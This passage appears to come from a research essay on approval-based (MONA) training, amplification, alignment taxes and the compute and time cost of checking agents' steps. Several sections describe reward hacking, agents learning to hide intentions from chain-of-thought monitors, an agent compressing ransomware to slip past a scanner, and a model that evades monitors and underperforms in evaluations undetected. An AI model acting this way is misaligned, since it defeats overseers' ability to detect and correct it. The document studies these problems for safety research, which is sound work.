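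Hubinger raised an exception for amplification by imitation, where the model only has to match the team and nobody has to predict the effects of its actions. Ngo found this reasonable but did not expect imitation to compete with other methods.

Developers can also choose how much of the result to show the overseer. In the discussion of *MONA* on LessWrong, Shah recommended that the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate effect of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. This would prevent many silly errors and seemed safe to him. It would help little with the email, though, because the overseer would see only that it had been sent.

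Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of approval rules. At the cautious end, the overseer imagines how it would finish the task itself and approves only actions that would help it do so. Under a somewhat looser rule, which they expect to be right in many cases, the overseer assumes that the agent will carry on but doesn't watch what it does. At the other extreme, the overseer lets the task run to its end in the real world and calculates approval from the final reward, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. In general, they expect each move toward that extreme to raise the observed reward and weaken the protection. Ngo preferred to start with a system trained largely on outcomes and add some myopic supervision.

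### Move 37

The best-known example of a good action that approval might miss is AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against top Go player Lee Sedol. Experts at first took the move for a blunder, but after the game they recognized it as brilliant. A human overseer rating each move in advance would probably have given it a low score, and training on those scores would have made AlphaGo less likely to play it. Byrnes quotes expert players who said their teachers would have slapped their wrists for moves like AlphaGo's. Farquhar and colleagues accept that learning such a move with their method would be difficult or impossible.

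David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, have since made this a general argument. In a passage reproduced in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they write that rewards based on human judgement usually put an "impenetrable ceiling" on an agent's performance, because the agent can't discover a better strategy if people fail to appreciate it. They conclude that agents need rewards from the environment itself to go far beyond what people already know.

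Move 37 is weaker evidence against approval than it first appears. According to the web page *AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol*, AlphaGo chose the move using tree search and a value network, which estimates who is likely to win from a given position. Together they rated the move highly before AlphaGo played it, so an assessor stronger than any human identified it as good in advance. Christiano's amplified overseer is supposed to be this kind of assessor.

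But AlphaGo's value network had learned from the results of a huge number of games. An overseer trained the same way would be relying on outcomes, even if it never saw how the current game ended. *MONA* forbids that, so a team of models would have to recognize the merit of move 37 by reasoning about the game. The example shows that human experts would have failed to approve a brilliant move, but it doesn't show whether such a team would have failed too.

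Go is also unusually well suited to outcome training, because a program can play millions of games at little cost and the score is never wrong. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when the score is imperfect, a strategy nobody understands may be a real discovery or may exploit a mistake in the scoring, and people can't always tell which. If the van agent cites a strange set of sources and gets an excellent score, it may have found useful evidence that analysts overlook, or the graders may have missed a problem.

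### Whether judging a step means predicting its effects

Shah also preferred approval because its mistakes seemed less dangerous. He mentioned a boat-racing program that went in circles because its reward function gave it points for doing so. A person approving each action would have stopped it. Ngo could answer that a person handing out rewards would also have stopped it, and Shah basically agreed. But Shah thought people were better at judging whether an action was sensible than at putting a value on a result.

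Ngo doubted that judging actions and judging outcomes were different skills. Nobody knows in advance how good a new kind of action is, so he expected an overseer to predict its result and then decide how good that result would be. It would then be easier to let the action happen and look at the result. To change his mind, someone would have to explain how to train an agent to a superhuman level at a task like Go without relying on outcomes. One possibility was to reward good reasoning steps for their own sake, but Ngo thought it would be very hard to say what those steps were.

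Shah replied that people usually judge actions by habits and rules of thumb, and work through the consequences only when they meet something unfamiliar. Most people reject killing one person to save five others with the victim's organs, for instance, and he didn't think they usually reach that view by predicting the results. An overseer more intelligent than its agent might likewise recognize a good step without working out all its consequences.

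Shah thought their main disagreement was whether an overseer can base approval on anything other than an estimate of how good an action's consequences are. Ngo broadly agreed and said the answer would depend on what happens during amplification, which he needed to think about more.

Each answer has different consequences for cost. Suppose Ngo is right, and the overseer can judge a step only by thinking through all the steps that might follow it. To review every step of the van report, it would have to imagine

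299 + 298 + … + 1 = 44,850 steps,

or about 150 for every step the agent takes. A task ten times as long would require about 1,500 imagined steps for each real one. The overseer could save effort by making rougher predictions or by reviewing a small sample of steps. Reviewing one step in a hundred would reduce the total for the van report to about 450. But sampling wouldn't make each prediction any easier, and it would leave the agent with fewer ratings to learn from.

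If Shah is right, the overseer can check each step against standards it already has. The van report then needs three hundred fairly short checks, and a task ten times as long needs about ten times as many. The cost could be modest, especially if a model does most of the checking.

The quality of the work would then depend on where those standards came from. Christiano noted that people often trust a kind of action because similar actions have worked before, and he thought an overseer that ignored this experience would be less competitive. But if the overseer relies on past results, an action that once fooled it may seem to have a good record. Established standards can also be wrong about something new, as when experts who had spent their lives learning to judge moves mistook move 37 for a blunder.

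## The case for accepting some loss of performance

Farquhar and his co-authors take a position between Christiano's and Ngo's. They expect training on approval to lose some reward. When they announced MONA, Farquhar hoped people would support such a design anyway if they were confident they would still get the benefits they wanted from AI, though he admitted this was a gamble. Whether people would support it also depends on what kind of loss they would have to accept.

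### A multiple and a ceiling

Byrnes describes the alignment tax on a scale that starts at 0%, where safety requires no sacrifice. At 100%, no amount of extra time, money or compute would let the safe system make and carry out plans as the unsafe one can. Byrnes considers 0% unrealistic, partly because waiting for people takes time and money. He wants to keep the tax low and above all to avoid 100%. He treats getting everyone to accept the tax as a separate, non-technical problem.

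He defined only the two extremes. One way to measure the cases between them is by the share of the safe system's cost that pays for safety. If an outcome-trained agent produces a van report for $2 and a system built from approved steps produces one for $6, that share is two-thirds. If the safe system costs m times as much as its rival, the share is 1 − 1/m, which approaches 100% only as m grows without limit.

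Some clients would pay $4 more for a report whose steps somebody had checked, and that difference will shrink as computing gets cheaper. But cheaper computing won't remove a ceiling on capability. If the outcome-trained agent has learned to forecast demand for vans from a pattern in job advertisements, and the overseer sees no reason to look at them, more calls to the same approved system won't produce that forecast.

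If the safer system costs enough times more to match the outcome-trained agent, the extra cost becomes, in practice, a limit on performance. Suppose the outcome-trained agent makes a good forecast 90% of the time, and the safer system can make several attempts and keep the best. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

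| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts needed to reach 90% | Extra compute | Share of cost that pays for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | none | 0% |
| 50% | 4 | 300% | 75% |
| 10% | 22 | 2,100% | 95% |
| 1% | 230 | 22,900% | 99.6% |
| 0% | no number is enough | unlimited | 100% |

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes somebody can recognize the good forecast among the attempts. An overseer who can't see why a method works may throw out the one attempt that used it. The money would be better spent on a stronger overseer, which is what amplification is meant to produce.

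### Three taxes on approval

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike separates performance taxes, development taxes and time-to-deployment taxes. He measures a performance tax by the extra compute a system needs at run time to recover the lost performance. If a developer always has to run the model twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. If 10% of tasks need four runs and the rest need one, it is 30%. (Leike wrote 40%, but that counts the one run those tasks would have needed anyway.) Leike's "100% tax" therefore means twice the compute, while Byrnes uses the term for a task the system can't do at all.

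Approval incurs all three of Leike's alignment taxes. Losing good strategies because the overseer rejects them is a performance tax, and so is the extra compute that runtime checks use on every task. Collecting ratings for training and building the overseer are development taxes. Testing the overseer before using it for training delays the release, which is a time-to-deployment tax. The client's own wait doesn't fit any of these categories.

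Leike's figures come from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. He guessed that developing it cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. Most of that effort didn't depend on the model's size, so the same work on a larger model would have been a smaller share of the total. A system built from approved steps might not get that saving if the overseer has to improve along with the agent. Practice also cut the time needed to align a model from about nine months to three, but Leike expected existing techniques to stop working on more capable models.

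The acceptable performance tax depends on what the AI system is used for. Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, but AI systems that do alignment research don't have to compete for customers. If that research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget without any tax, a 1,000% tax would raise it to 11%. He thought a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable for alignment research, provided it didn't compound from one generation of models to the next.

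This is probably the best argument that parity is unnecessary, but it applies only where a larger budget can make up for the lost performance. If alignment research requires ideas that the overseer can't recognize, even a budget a hundred times larger won't provide them.

### When the tax is worth paying

Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to improve their monitoring before resorting to MONA. They thought people could still notice and correct most reward hacking. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures and don't trust the monitor to catch them all.

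In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a company trains an agent to make money using a computer, and the agent discovers ransomware. A basic scan of outgoing code catches it. But if the company uses ordinary reinforcement learning and penalizes the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent isn't rewarded for compressing the code, because compression doesn't make the step look more useful to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. They conclude that even current systems shouldn't combine a monitor's penalty with training over the full length of a task, unless the developer can tolerate hidden reasoning.

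*CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper on models' written reasoning, found much the same. Adding a monitor's judgment to the reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents at first, but too much of this training taught them to hide their intentions while they kept cheating. Developers might therefore have to give up strong training pressure on the reasoning, a sacrifice the paper called a "monitorability tax".

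Farquhar and colleagues expect monitoring to stop being enough as agents become more capable than their overseers. They say developers should presume, once models seem able to copy themselves, that some important reward hacks will escape detection or resist correction. They think MONA may then be necessary, though not sufficient.

Their advice assumed that agents were weak and did fairly low-stakes work, but this is no longer true. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released that September, as able to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) points to recent incidents, including one during its own testing, in which agents didn't behave as intended.

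It is harder to tell whether serious failures now go undetected. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors, but mainly when testers instructed it to. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor. That is encouraging, but a low count is weaker evidence of good behaviour when the model is also harder to monitor.

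### Paying compute for easier oversight

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured a trade of this kind. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and monitorability is how well a monitor can predict things about the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. OpenAI pretrained a family of models with amounts of compute that varied a hundredfold, then trained each with reinforcement learning on the same problems. It ran the models at different levels of reasoning effort and compared their monitorability at equal capability.

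A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor, but it used more compute. OpenAI used the term "monitorability tax" both for this extra compute and for a small loss of capability. If a developer instead uses the extra compute to let the larger model reason for longer, the larger model does slightly better than the smaller one but is harder to monitor.

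OpenAI trained each model only once, tested capability on problems much like those in training, and left waiting time out of the comparison. No overseer rated steps in advance and nobody divided the tasks, so the experiment didn't test either half of the design that combines amplification with approval. It is evidence that using more compute can make oversight easier, but it doesn't show that approval would be affordable.

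In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained an open model to reason more briefly, which saves compute but leaves a monitor less to read. To restore monitorability, they then trained it again so that its reasoning revealed more about its answer. On difficult science questions, the second stage recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability and kept 80.2% of the compute savings. The results were worse on competition mathematics, where it recovered 23.6% of the loss and more than a quarter of the savings were lost.

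The outlook for the largest models has worsened since OpenAI's experiment. In December 2025, the company found that reinforcement learning at the scale it then used did not materially reduce monitorability. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that an apparent decline on one test came from statistical noise. But Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts further decline as models grow more intelligent. Better base models can reason more without writing anything down, and reinforcement learning can increase their control over what they do write. AISI's tests also indicate that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

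Greater capability doesn't always have this effect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and inconsistent link between the two in models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, but these models are tiny by current standards.

Running the monitor also adds a modest amount of compute. According to TNW's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI's expanded system uses roughly 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. Replacing a larger model with a smaller one that reasons for longer could eventually limit performance, however, because it works only while the extra reasoning lets the smaller model catch up. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, who thought Astra could solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". If the best models need little visible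 reasoning, a developer who insists on it gives up more performance than before.

### Waiting until the danger shows

A developer who waits until the danger is visible before accepting a loss of performance may be too late. One reader of *MONA* asked why companies hadn't already adopted the method if it could produce useful agents. Shah, a member of the MONA team, declined to speculate about companies' reasons, but said that serious reward hacking was still rare, so developers probably wouldn't want MONA yet.

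Another reader doubted that developers who couldn't see long-term problems would ever notice that MONA had solved them. One of the team replied with the example of a coding agent that learns to leave out error checks because programs run faster without them. Bugs turn up after release, and everyone assumes they were too hard to foresee. An agent trained with MONA wouldn't learn to skip the checks, and the company might eventually notice that the agent's code caused fewer bugs.

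The same team member expected a developer's first attempt at MONA to go badly if the developer waited until problems arose, because giving useful approval takes practice. InstructGPT's nine months give some idea of how long a first attempt can take. A company in a crisis would have to delay its product for that long or release it without MONA's protection. This is a good reason to start research early, but MONA's core team had moved on to other work and could only hope that others would continue the research.

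The reader also suggested that developers disclose enough about their training for outsiders to spot the problem. The team member thought developers would have to be drastically more open, which would conflict with security and with companies' commercial interests.

A developer who waits for clear signs of trouble relies on monitors that are getting worse at finding them, which makes waiting even riskier. Farquhar and colleagues partly avoid this problem by tying their advice to abilities that a developer can test for before any accident happens, such as a model's ability to copy itself. But OpenAI found that Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught. If a developer switches late, an agent that has learned to cheat might also keep doing so after the incentive is gone.

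The middle position is therefore much stronger if developers accept some of the performance loss early, by practising on realistic tasks and using approval first where a hidden failure would be intolerable.

### Safety work that improves the product

Developers may not need to accept any loss of performance. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that some safety techniques make systems more capable, so developers adopt them for commercial reasons. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Leike reported that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times larger. Anthropic found in 2022 that its alignment training improved large models but made models with fewer than about 10 billion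 parameters somewhat less capable.

The post also presents OpenAI's o1 as the strongest evidence that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both safety and capability. That would considerably strengthen the case for approval, but it fits poorly with OpenAI's own description of its reasoning models in December 2025, which is much closer to training on outcomes. OpenAI said that training finds whatever reasoning best helps a model reach a high-reward answer, and that the chain of thought is kept private, so the model isn't penalized for what it thinks there.

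One reader objected that human feedback usually rewards helpfulness and harmlessness together, and that a developer who rewarded only helpfulness would probably get a more capable system. Suppose feedback raises the share of van reports that clients accept from 60% to 80%, and extra caution then lowers it to 77%. Compared with using no feedback, the combination is a gain of 17 points, or a negative tax. But a rival could copy the feedback without the caution and stay at 80%, three points ahead of the safer company.

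*Pop culture alignment research and taxes* raises the possibility that a negative tax is temporary. Human feedback improved chatbots at a time when people could usually tell a good answer from a bad one, but the gain could disappear on work that people can't judge.

Training on approval may also improve performance in some cases. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, the agent trained with MONA earned less reward than the agent trained on outcomes but wrote better code, according to tests that neither had trained on. A developer who looked only at the training reward would have concluded that the MONA agent performed worse.

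## What many checked calls cost in compute and time

Training on approval may sometimes produce better work than the reward suggests, but every check uses computation, and some keep the client waiting. The added computation and delay depend mostly on how often a single step goes wrong and how many steps have to run one after another.

### A million moves without an error

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of D disks takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. In tests published in 2025, leading language models that wrote out the whole solution usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

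In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested their system, MAKER, on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The puzzle requires 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made all of them correctly.

MAKER uses a separate model call for each move. The call receives the rules, a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position and the previous move. It returns one move and the resulting position, which goes to the next call. The system repeats each call several times and counts identical answers as votes. An answer wins when it leads every other answer by a set number of votes.

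The system also throws away answers that are too long or break the required format, since these often come from faulty reasoning. The model was GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Its short answers gave a wrong move about once in a thousand times, but answers longer than 700 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) were wrong about one time in ten.

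### How the cost grows

Suppose a task has s steps and the model gets each one right with probability p. Each call handles m steps, and an answer needs a lead of k votes to win. Meyerson and colleagues simplify the vote to a race between the correct answer and a single wrong one. The probability of completing the whole task without an error is then

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s/m)

and the expected cost is about

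c × s × k / (p^(m−1) × (2p − 1)),

where c is the cost of asking for one step once. Asking for every step once, with no votes, costs c × s. The rest of the formula is the overhead.

With one step per call, the overhead is k/(2p − 1), where k is the required lead in votes and p is the probability that a vote is correct. Each vote raises the correct answer's lead by one with probability p and lowers it by one otherwise, so the lead grows by 2p − 1 per vote on average. At p = 0.9, it grows by 0.8 per vote, and a lead of eight takes about ten votes. If p is below one half, the wrong answer tends to get ahead, and adding votes makes a wrong result more likely.

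The lead doesn't have to grow much as tasks get longer. At p = 0.9, raising the lead k by one makes the wrong answer about nine times less likely to win, which is enough for a task nine times as long. So k grows with ln s, the natural logarithm of the number of steps, and the total cost grows as s ln s. To have a 95% chance of getting all three hundred steps right, the van report would need a lead of four and cost about five times as much as a single pass. The puzzle is about 3,500 times as long, but it needs a lead of only eight and costs ten times as much as a single pass.

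Giving each call more steps can take far more compute, because two answers match only if they agree on every step. With m steps per call, the share of answers that match either the correct one or its rival is p^(m−1). At p = 0.9 and ten steps per call, this share is 39%, and the other 61% use compute without adding a useful vote. Each further step reduces the share by a tenth of its value, so the compute needed grows exponentially with m.

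The table applies the formulas to the 20-disk puzzle with a 95% chance of a perfect run. Each entry is a multiple of the cost of one pass.

| Chance that a step is right | 1 step per call | 10 steps per call | 100 steps per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 4.1 | 4.5 | 8.3 |
| 90% | 10 | 23 | about 254,000 |

At 99.9% accuracy per step, which is close to what GPT-4.1-mini achieved, a lead of three votes is enough if each call handles one step. MAKER used this lead. The run then costs about three times as much as a single pass.

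Meyerson and colleagues argue for dividing tasks into the smallest possible steps. Their formulas support this strongly when steps are unreliable, but much less when they are reliable. At 99.9% accuracy per step, blocks of a hundred moves cost less than single moves, because there are fewer votes to win and a lead of two is enough. Only very large blocks become impractical. With 10,000 moves per call, the cost is about 44,000 times that of a single pass. The calculation is generous to large blocks because it assumes that accuracy per step stays the same in longer answers, whereas models tend to become less reliable as their context fills up. Still, a developer with a very accurate model would have a financial reason to use larger blocks, even if an overseer found them harder to judge.

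Even with a threefold overhead, a system built on a cheap model can cost less than one that uses a more expensive model. Some reasoning models cost so much per token that calling them once per move would have cost more than running GPT-4.1-mini with votes, even if they had never made a mistake.

### What the votes did not check

MAKER's result shows that a model can carry out a plan it is given, since every prompt included the winning strategy. Nobody has a strategy like that for deciding whether there is room for another maker of electric vans. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short computer program also solves the puzzle, but they chose it to test whether a model can follow instructions a million times in a row.

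The experiment tested dividing the work and checking it while the system ran, but it didn't test approval. A vote measures whether samples from one model agree, not whether a step is useful. If the model consistently predicts that manufacturers answer courteous emails more often than short ones, a vote among a hundred samples will pick the courteous email even if that prediction is wrong.

Even on the puzzle, errors were not fully independent. In a preliminary test on 10,000 moves, two runs of the model never got the same move wrong. But over the full million moves, the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected by chance, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long and badly formatted answers removed some of these shared errors. The formulas don't account for shared errors, and in a long task a single step that the model usually gets wrong can make the whole task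 fail.

An overseer's checks might take less compute than voting. Suppose the model gets 90% of the van report's steps right. The overseer accepts every good step, catches 95% of the bad ones and sends them back, and each check takes as much compute as a step. The report then takes about 2.2 times the compute of a single pass. But about 0.55% of the accepted steps are still wrong, so only 19% of reports have all three hundred steps right. Adding a second overseer, whose mistakes are independent of the first's, raises the share of fully correct reports to 92%, at about 3.2 times the compute of a single pass. Voting raises it to 95%, at five times the compute of a single pass.

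If the two overseers are copies of the same model, though, they will probably miss many of the same errors, and the second check will be much less useful. But a market report can still be good despite a clumsy search or a badly worded note, so one check may be enough for most of its three hundred steps, with more for those that could spoil the result.

### When dividing the work saves money

Dividing a task can also reduce its cost if it keeps a model from reading material it doesn't need. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) tests a system that keeps a long text outside the model, in a programming environment. The main model writes code to search the text and can pass extracts to other model calls. In the paper's main tests, GPT-5 searched the text and the smaller GPT-5-mini read the extracts.

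One test used 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark for research agents. Each question came with 1,000 documents totalling 6 to 11 million tokens, far more than GPT-5 can read at once, and the answer required information from several of them. The system got 91.3% right at an average cost of $0.99 per question. Zhang and colleagues extrapolated from the price per token to estimate that GPT-5-mini would cost $1.50 to $2.75 just to read all the documents.

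That comparison favors the system, because few people would pay a model to read a thousand documents when it could search them. An agent that repeatedly summarized what it had read cost $0.57 per question and got 70.5% right. One with an ordinary search tool cost $0.71 and got 51%. OpenCode, a coding agent that had the documents in a file, got 94% right, but Zhang and colleagues list no cost for it. Their own system got 88% right for $0.44 when it made no calls to other models, so most of the benefit seems to have come from keeping the documents outside the model and searching them with code. Passing extracts to other calls added about three percentage points and more than doubled the average cost, although costs varied widely between questions. Versions in which the calls could make further calls averaged $0.51 and $0.55 and got 92% right.

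The extra calls were more useful when the answer depended on nearly every line of a text. On a test that required comparing pairs of entries throughout a list, GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100 at $0.16 per question. The system without extra calls scored 43.9 at $0.69. Adding the calls raised the score to 58 and cut the cost to $0.33. On a simpler test, where each entry needed a label but no comparison, the system scored 56 to GPT-5's 44 but cost three times as much, at $0.43 instead of $0.14.

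These results are about dividing the work, and no overseer approved the steps, but they suggest one way a check could save more than it costs. Zhang and colleagues found that the median run of their system cost less than the median run of the model alone, but a few runs in which the system had trouble finding an answer pushed the average above it. An overseer who noticed such a run early could stop it.

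### Overheads measured in working agents

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, built a supervisor for teams of agents. They considered it too expensive to have a model check every interaction, so simple rules trigger the supervisor when an agent hits an error, repeats itself, has taken a certain number of steps or receives a very long page. The supervisor can then correct a mistake, suggest a better approach, shorten the page or let the agent carry on.

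Lin and colleagues tested the supervisor on GAIA, a set of questions that require web research and other tools. Without the supervisor, the team of agents used about 528,000 tokens per question. With it, the total fell by 30% to 371,000, including the supervisor's own share of about 15%. The team answered 50.9% of the questions correctly either way, but the average time per question rose by 37%, from 234 to 321 seconds. Nearly all of the delay came from shortening long pages. When the researchers switched that function off, the time fell to 236 seconds, but the reduction in tokens also shrank to 16%.

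The team was wasting many tokens before it had a supervisor. AWorld, another agent system in the same comparison, answered 60% of the questions with 128,000 tokens each. A supervisor would probably save less in a system that was already efficient, and it would still use tokens of its own. The supervisor's checks added about 18% to the tokens the supervised agents used.

*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured a different kind of check. A planner writes the steps for a task, and before the agent acts, a verifier checks the whole plan for problems such as missing information or a tool that doesn't exist. The planner can revise the plan up to four times, and the agent then carries out the approved plan. On 164 customer service tasks for an airline and a retailer, the researchers compared this arrangement with the same agent following an unchecked plan.

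| Model | Change in tokens | Change in time spent on model calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +3% | +22% |
| GPT-4.1 | +12% | +7% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | −3% | −1% |

These are net figures, so the later work that a check prevents can offset some or all of the resources the check uses. But the checks did not clearly improve results on these tasks. With GPT-5.4, the agent completed 51% of them with unchecked plans and 46% with checked ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that plans may go out of date when a customer's replies change the situation. The checks helped much more on two other tests of tool use. In one, the share of GPT-5.4's runs with no invalid actions rose from 47% to 94%, though the researchers didn't measure the resources each method used there.

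More thorough checking could take much more compute and time. In a separate experiment with the same tasks and starting plans, a GPT-5.4 verifier that could examine up to five versions of the plan added 40,700 tokens and 177 seconds per task, with no measurable gain in completed tasks. In the main comparison, the agent with unchecked plans had averaged about 95,000 tokens and 68 seconds per task. Using the weaker GPT-4.1 as the verifier added only 7,100 tokens and 31 seconds, but the agent's completion rate was then 8.5 percentage points lower.

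Neither study measured how much compute and time the full design would take. Lin and colleagues checked only some of the steps. Rezaeian and colleagues checked whether plans could be carried out, a narrower question than whether each step is a good idea. Both added checks to existing models, so neither tested training on approval.

An overseer who rates every step also has to read enough to judge it. Suppose each of the van report's three hundred steps adds 500 tokens to the record. Reading the whole record up to the current step, every time, takes

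500 × (1 + 2 + … + 300) = 22.6 million tokens.

An agent that works alone also rereads its record as it goes, so this overseer would roughly double the amount of reading. If the overseer instead reads the latest step and a 2,000-token summary, the total falls to 750,000 tokens, about one-thirtieth as much. But the summary may leave out something the overseer needed to know.

### Work that has to wait

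The difference between computation and elapsed time is clearest in MAKER. If each move takes two seconds, an illustrative assumption, 1,048,575 moves in a row take about 24 days. Voting adds computation but little time, because the system can request three answers at once. Requesting them one at a time would take about 73 days. Extra processors can't shorten the 24 days, because each move starts from the position the previous move produced.

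Meyerson and colleagues could avoid this wait when they measured the model's accuracy, because they knew the correct position before every move and could ask about thousands of moves at the same time. Someone with a real task doesn't know the intermediate results in advance.

Few tasks are as strictly sequential as the puzzle. A task's delay depends on its longest chain of steps that must each wait for the one before. Suppose the longest chain in the van report has 40 steps, because separate calls can research the manufacturers at the same time. If each step and each check takes two seconds, the report takes 160 seconds. A single agent doing all 300 steps in order without checks would take ten minutes. The checked system would use more computation but finish in about a quarter of the time.

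That advantage comes from dividing the work, which teams of agents trained on outcomes can also do. A team like Kimi K2.5's could follow the same 40-step chain without checks and finish in 80 seconds, half the time the checked system takes.

Developers can avoid some of this delay by letting the agent start reading search results while the overseer is still considering the search. If the overseer rejects the search, the system discards that work. This wastes a little computation but saves time when the overseer approves most steps. It works only for steps the system can undo, so an email to a manufacturer, a payment or a change to a customer's records has to wait for approval.

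Zhang and colleagues made all their calls one after another, so their running times are weak evidence of how fast a divided system could be. They expected that making calls in parallel could speed up their system considerably.

All these delays come from checks made while the system is working for a client. If a developer uses approval only in training, the checks happen before release and the client doesn't wait for them. If distillation also works well enough to replace the tree of calls with one call, most of the delay from dividing the work disappears too. Checking at run time therefore adds compute and time only if the developer keeps it as a safeguard, perhaps because training on approval had not made the model trustworthy enough.

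### What a person's approval costs

A check by a person costs far more than a check by a model, which may cost a fraction of a cent. At $60 an hour, a reviewer who spends thirty seconds on each of the van report's three hundred steps costs $150. If an outcome-trained agent can produce the report for $2, as in the earlier example, adding human approval raises the cost to $152, or 76 times as much. At the same rate, reviewing every move of the 20-disk puzzle would take about 8,700 hours, or more than four years of full-time work, and cost about $524,000.

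Sampling makes human review affordable. A person who reviews one step in a hundred checks three steps per van report, for $1.50. But a random sample will usually miss a single bad step, so it is better suited to training or auditing a model than to stopping a particular mistake. To stop mistakes, the system has to pick out the steps that need a person. If a model sends 2% of the steps to a reviewer, the reviewer's time for those six steps costs $3 per report.

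The delay can then matter more than the reviewers' wages. If it takes ten minutes for a reviewer to become free at each of the six steps, the client waits an extra hour for three minutes of reviewing. A company could keep reviewers on call, but it would have to pay them while they waited. It could also group several steps into one review, as long as the later steps don't depend on the earlier ones. An analyst's client may not mind an extra hour, but even a ten-minute wait could make human approval useless for an agent that is talking to a customer or responding to a cyberattack.

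### What a threefold overhead means in months

An overhead in compute matters less when compute is growing quickly. Suppose the world's capacity to run AI agents grows 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, capacity grows threefold in

12 × ln 3 / ln 4.6 = 8.6 months.

A system that uses three times as much compute per task is therefore about nine months behind in the number of tasks the world's chips could handle. Slower growth would lengthen the lag, and the table also shows how long it would be if capacity grew only 2.5-fold a year.

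| Compute per task, relative to the rival | Lag at 4.6-fold growth a year | Lag at 2.5-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 1.4 months | 2.4 months |
| 2 times | 5.5 months | 9.1 months |
| 3 times | 8.6 months | 14.4 months |
| 10 times | 18 months | 30 months |

The first row is close to the compute needed to check only flagged steps, before counting any savings. The last row is the compute needed to use votes to get a million steps all correct when one in ten goes wrong. A developer with a modest lead could absorb the extra compute if the full design stayed near the low end, but would need a lead of a year and a half at the high end.

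Waiting nine months doesn't close the gap, because the rival's capacity grows too. As long as the safer developer's system needs three times as much compute per task, it can run only a third as many tasks on the same chips. The rival can also use its spare compute for longer reasoning or several attempts at each task, and do better work for the same money. Not every company's capacity grows at the world's average rate, and a developer that can't get more chips has to serve fewer clients or charge them more.

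More chips let a company run more van reports at once, but they don't lower the reviewer's wages or make the reviewer available sooner. A chain of 40 checked steps also takes as long as before unless each call becomes faster.

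## Whether hard tasks can be split into separately approved parts

All these estimates assume that someone has already divided the work into steps that make sense on their own. That was easy for the Towers of Hanoi, because MAKER's prompts contained the whole strategy. Critics of amplification doubt that anyone can do the same for hard intellectual work, such as inventing a new method or designing a complicated machine.

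### Agents that last a day

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in writing to Christiano's scheme in March 2018. He imagined copies of an agent that each run for at most a day, starting with a knowledge of arithmetic and able to learn algebra by the evening. He asked how any number of these copies could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that relies on advanced calculus. The one-day limit came from Christiano's plan, because the model would learn from examples of people at work and nobody could collect enough examples if each took a month.

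People can sometimes explain a difficult idea with a metaphor, such as describing a second derivative as acceleration to someone who has never studied calculus. Yudkowsky thought no metaphor for Hessian-free optimization was good enough to design with, and that the copies could therefore succeed only by following the rules of a larger program that none of them understood. He compared them to the person in John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows only English follows written instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. Yudkowsky thought the whole room could understand Chinese even though the person inside didn't.

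Splitting a task into steps can hide its purpose, which is a problem for safety as well as capability. If good people carry out the steps of a program and none of them can see what it is for, their good intentions have no effect on what it does. An overseer could approve every step without knowing what the steps would do together.

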